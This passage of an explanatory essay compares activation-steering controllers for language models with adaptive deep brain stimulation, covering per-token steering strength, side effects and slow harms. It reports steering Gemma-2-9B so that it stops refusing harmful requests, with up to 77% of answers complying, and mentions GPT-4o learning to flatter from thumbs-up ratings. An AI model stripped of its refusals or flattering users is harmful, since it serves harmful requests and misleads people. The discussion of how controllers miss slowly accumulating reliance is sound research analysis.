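On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original PID steering had no useful effect, but a PID controller that measured the live activation worked. Measuring the activation seems to have mattered more there than the choice of control law. The target still depends on a strength that someone has to pick. Skifstad and colleagues tuned the remaining parameters by experiment, and they list sensitivity to these choices as a limitation.

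### Strength that depends on the text

Another group adjusts the strength without setting a target. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared steering with ordinary prompting by measuring how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. It changed them strongly at some tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small function λ that reads the activation and decides how much steering each token should get:

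x′ = x + α × λ(x) × v

Varying the steering strength by token has a similar rationale to adaptive DBS, which stimulates only when the patient needs it. In tests that steered Llama-3.2-3B towards personality traits, the trait score at equal coherence rose from 79 to 91 out of 100 when the strength varied by token. The method did not always beat a plain prompt on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when prompted and at most 72% when steered. The tested models had 2 to 9 billion parameters. A person still has to set the overall strength α.

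In both fields, a person still calibrates the system. The Berlin clinicians adjusted thresholds and limits, and the steering researchers adjust multipliers, targets and overall strengths.

### When the signal and the outcome part

Steering can fail even when the measured result looks perfect. To test how much control their method gave, Skifstad and colleagues used it to stop Gemma-2-9B from refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell from 100% to zero, but only 14% of the answers did what the request asked. The rest avoided it without openly refusing. When the researchers steered at every token instead of only the last, 77% did what was asked.

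In the same study, steering Qwen-2.5-32B towards truthful answers raised its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 55 to 85 but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 83 to 75. The researchers noticed the drop because they had deliberately kept the knowledge test out of the tuning. A measure that nobody optimises is a good way to check a controller, though it can only detect damage to the abilities it covers.

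In DBS, a misleading signal can lead the controller to worsen a patient's symptoms. Dyskinetic movement disturbs the recording, and the device may register the disturbance as high beta power and add current, which makes the dyskinesia worse. Busch and colleagues saw dyskinetic periods in four of their eight patients even though the amplitude was adapting properly. In one patient, a test in the clinic confirmed that the rise in "beta" during walking came mostly from movement. The team switched to recording from the side of the brain with less disturbance, lowered the upper amplitude limit and set the device to wait 3.6 seconds before reacting.

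It is sometimes unclear which measure is right. About 45% of ADAPT-PD participants preferred adaptive DBS although their diaries showed fewer hours of good "on" time than with constant stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients may value steadier days or a sense of control, which a diary of hours does not capture. Expectation could also explain the preference, since participants knew they were receiving the new treatment. Following patients' preference would have the same weakness as training GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, which taught it to flatter.

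An automatic controller may work better with a signal closer to the symptom. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes work in Helen Bronte-Stewart's laboratory on people whose feet freeze while walking. Their beta bursts last longer, especially during a freeze, so the device adjusted stimulation in response to burst length. At 140 hertz, this adaptive stimulation improved walking, but no more than constant stimulation did.

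### Slow harms and fast signals

A fast controller can prevent a slow harm only if it measures something that predicts the harm. This may be possible for hypomania, since much of the delay in detecting it comes after it has begun. A device that recognised it could shorten that delay by days or weeks. Beta activity cannot serve as the signal because it is a poor indicator of mood. A controller that follows beta could keep adding current for a stiff patient who is becoming manic.

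Harms that take longer to begin are even harder to detect. *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker* used short tests of gamma activity, which could not assess dyskinesia that sometimes starts only after minutes or hours of strong stimulation. A signal that looks good in such tests may have been measured before the harm could appear.

Controllers for language models work on an even shorter timescale. They correct activations while the model processes a single token, but emotional reliance on a chatbot may grow over weeks. Suppose a controller scores each message from 0 to 1 for encouraging reliance and intervenes above 0.5. A user who receives 200 messages that each score 0.1 will never trigger it, although the scores add up to 20. An integral term is meant to correct small errors that persist, but in PID steering it adds up errors across layers and starts again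 at the next token. To detect the pattern in the 200 messages, it would have to keep a total for each user over weeks. The developer would then need to store sensitive records and show that the total predicts harm, which nobody has yet done.

Until such a signal exists, the safest arrangement is probably a fast controller that works within narrow limits, with a person who reviews those limits using evidence gathered more slowly. The Berlin team did roughly this. The device moved the amplitude by at most one milliamp, patients answered questionnaires at home for about two weeks in each mode, and clinicians changed the thresholds and limits at visits. The questionnaires also left gaps, since patients completed only 59% of them on constant stimulation and 50% on adaptive DBS.
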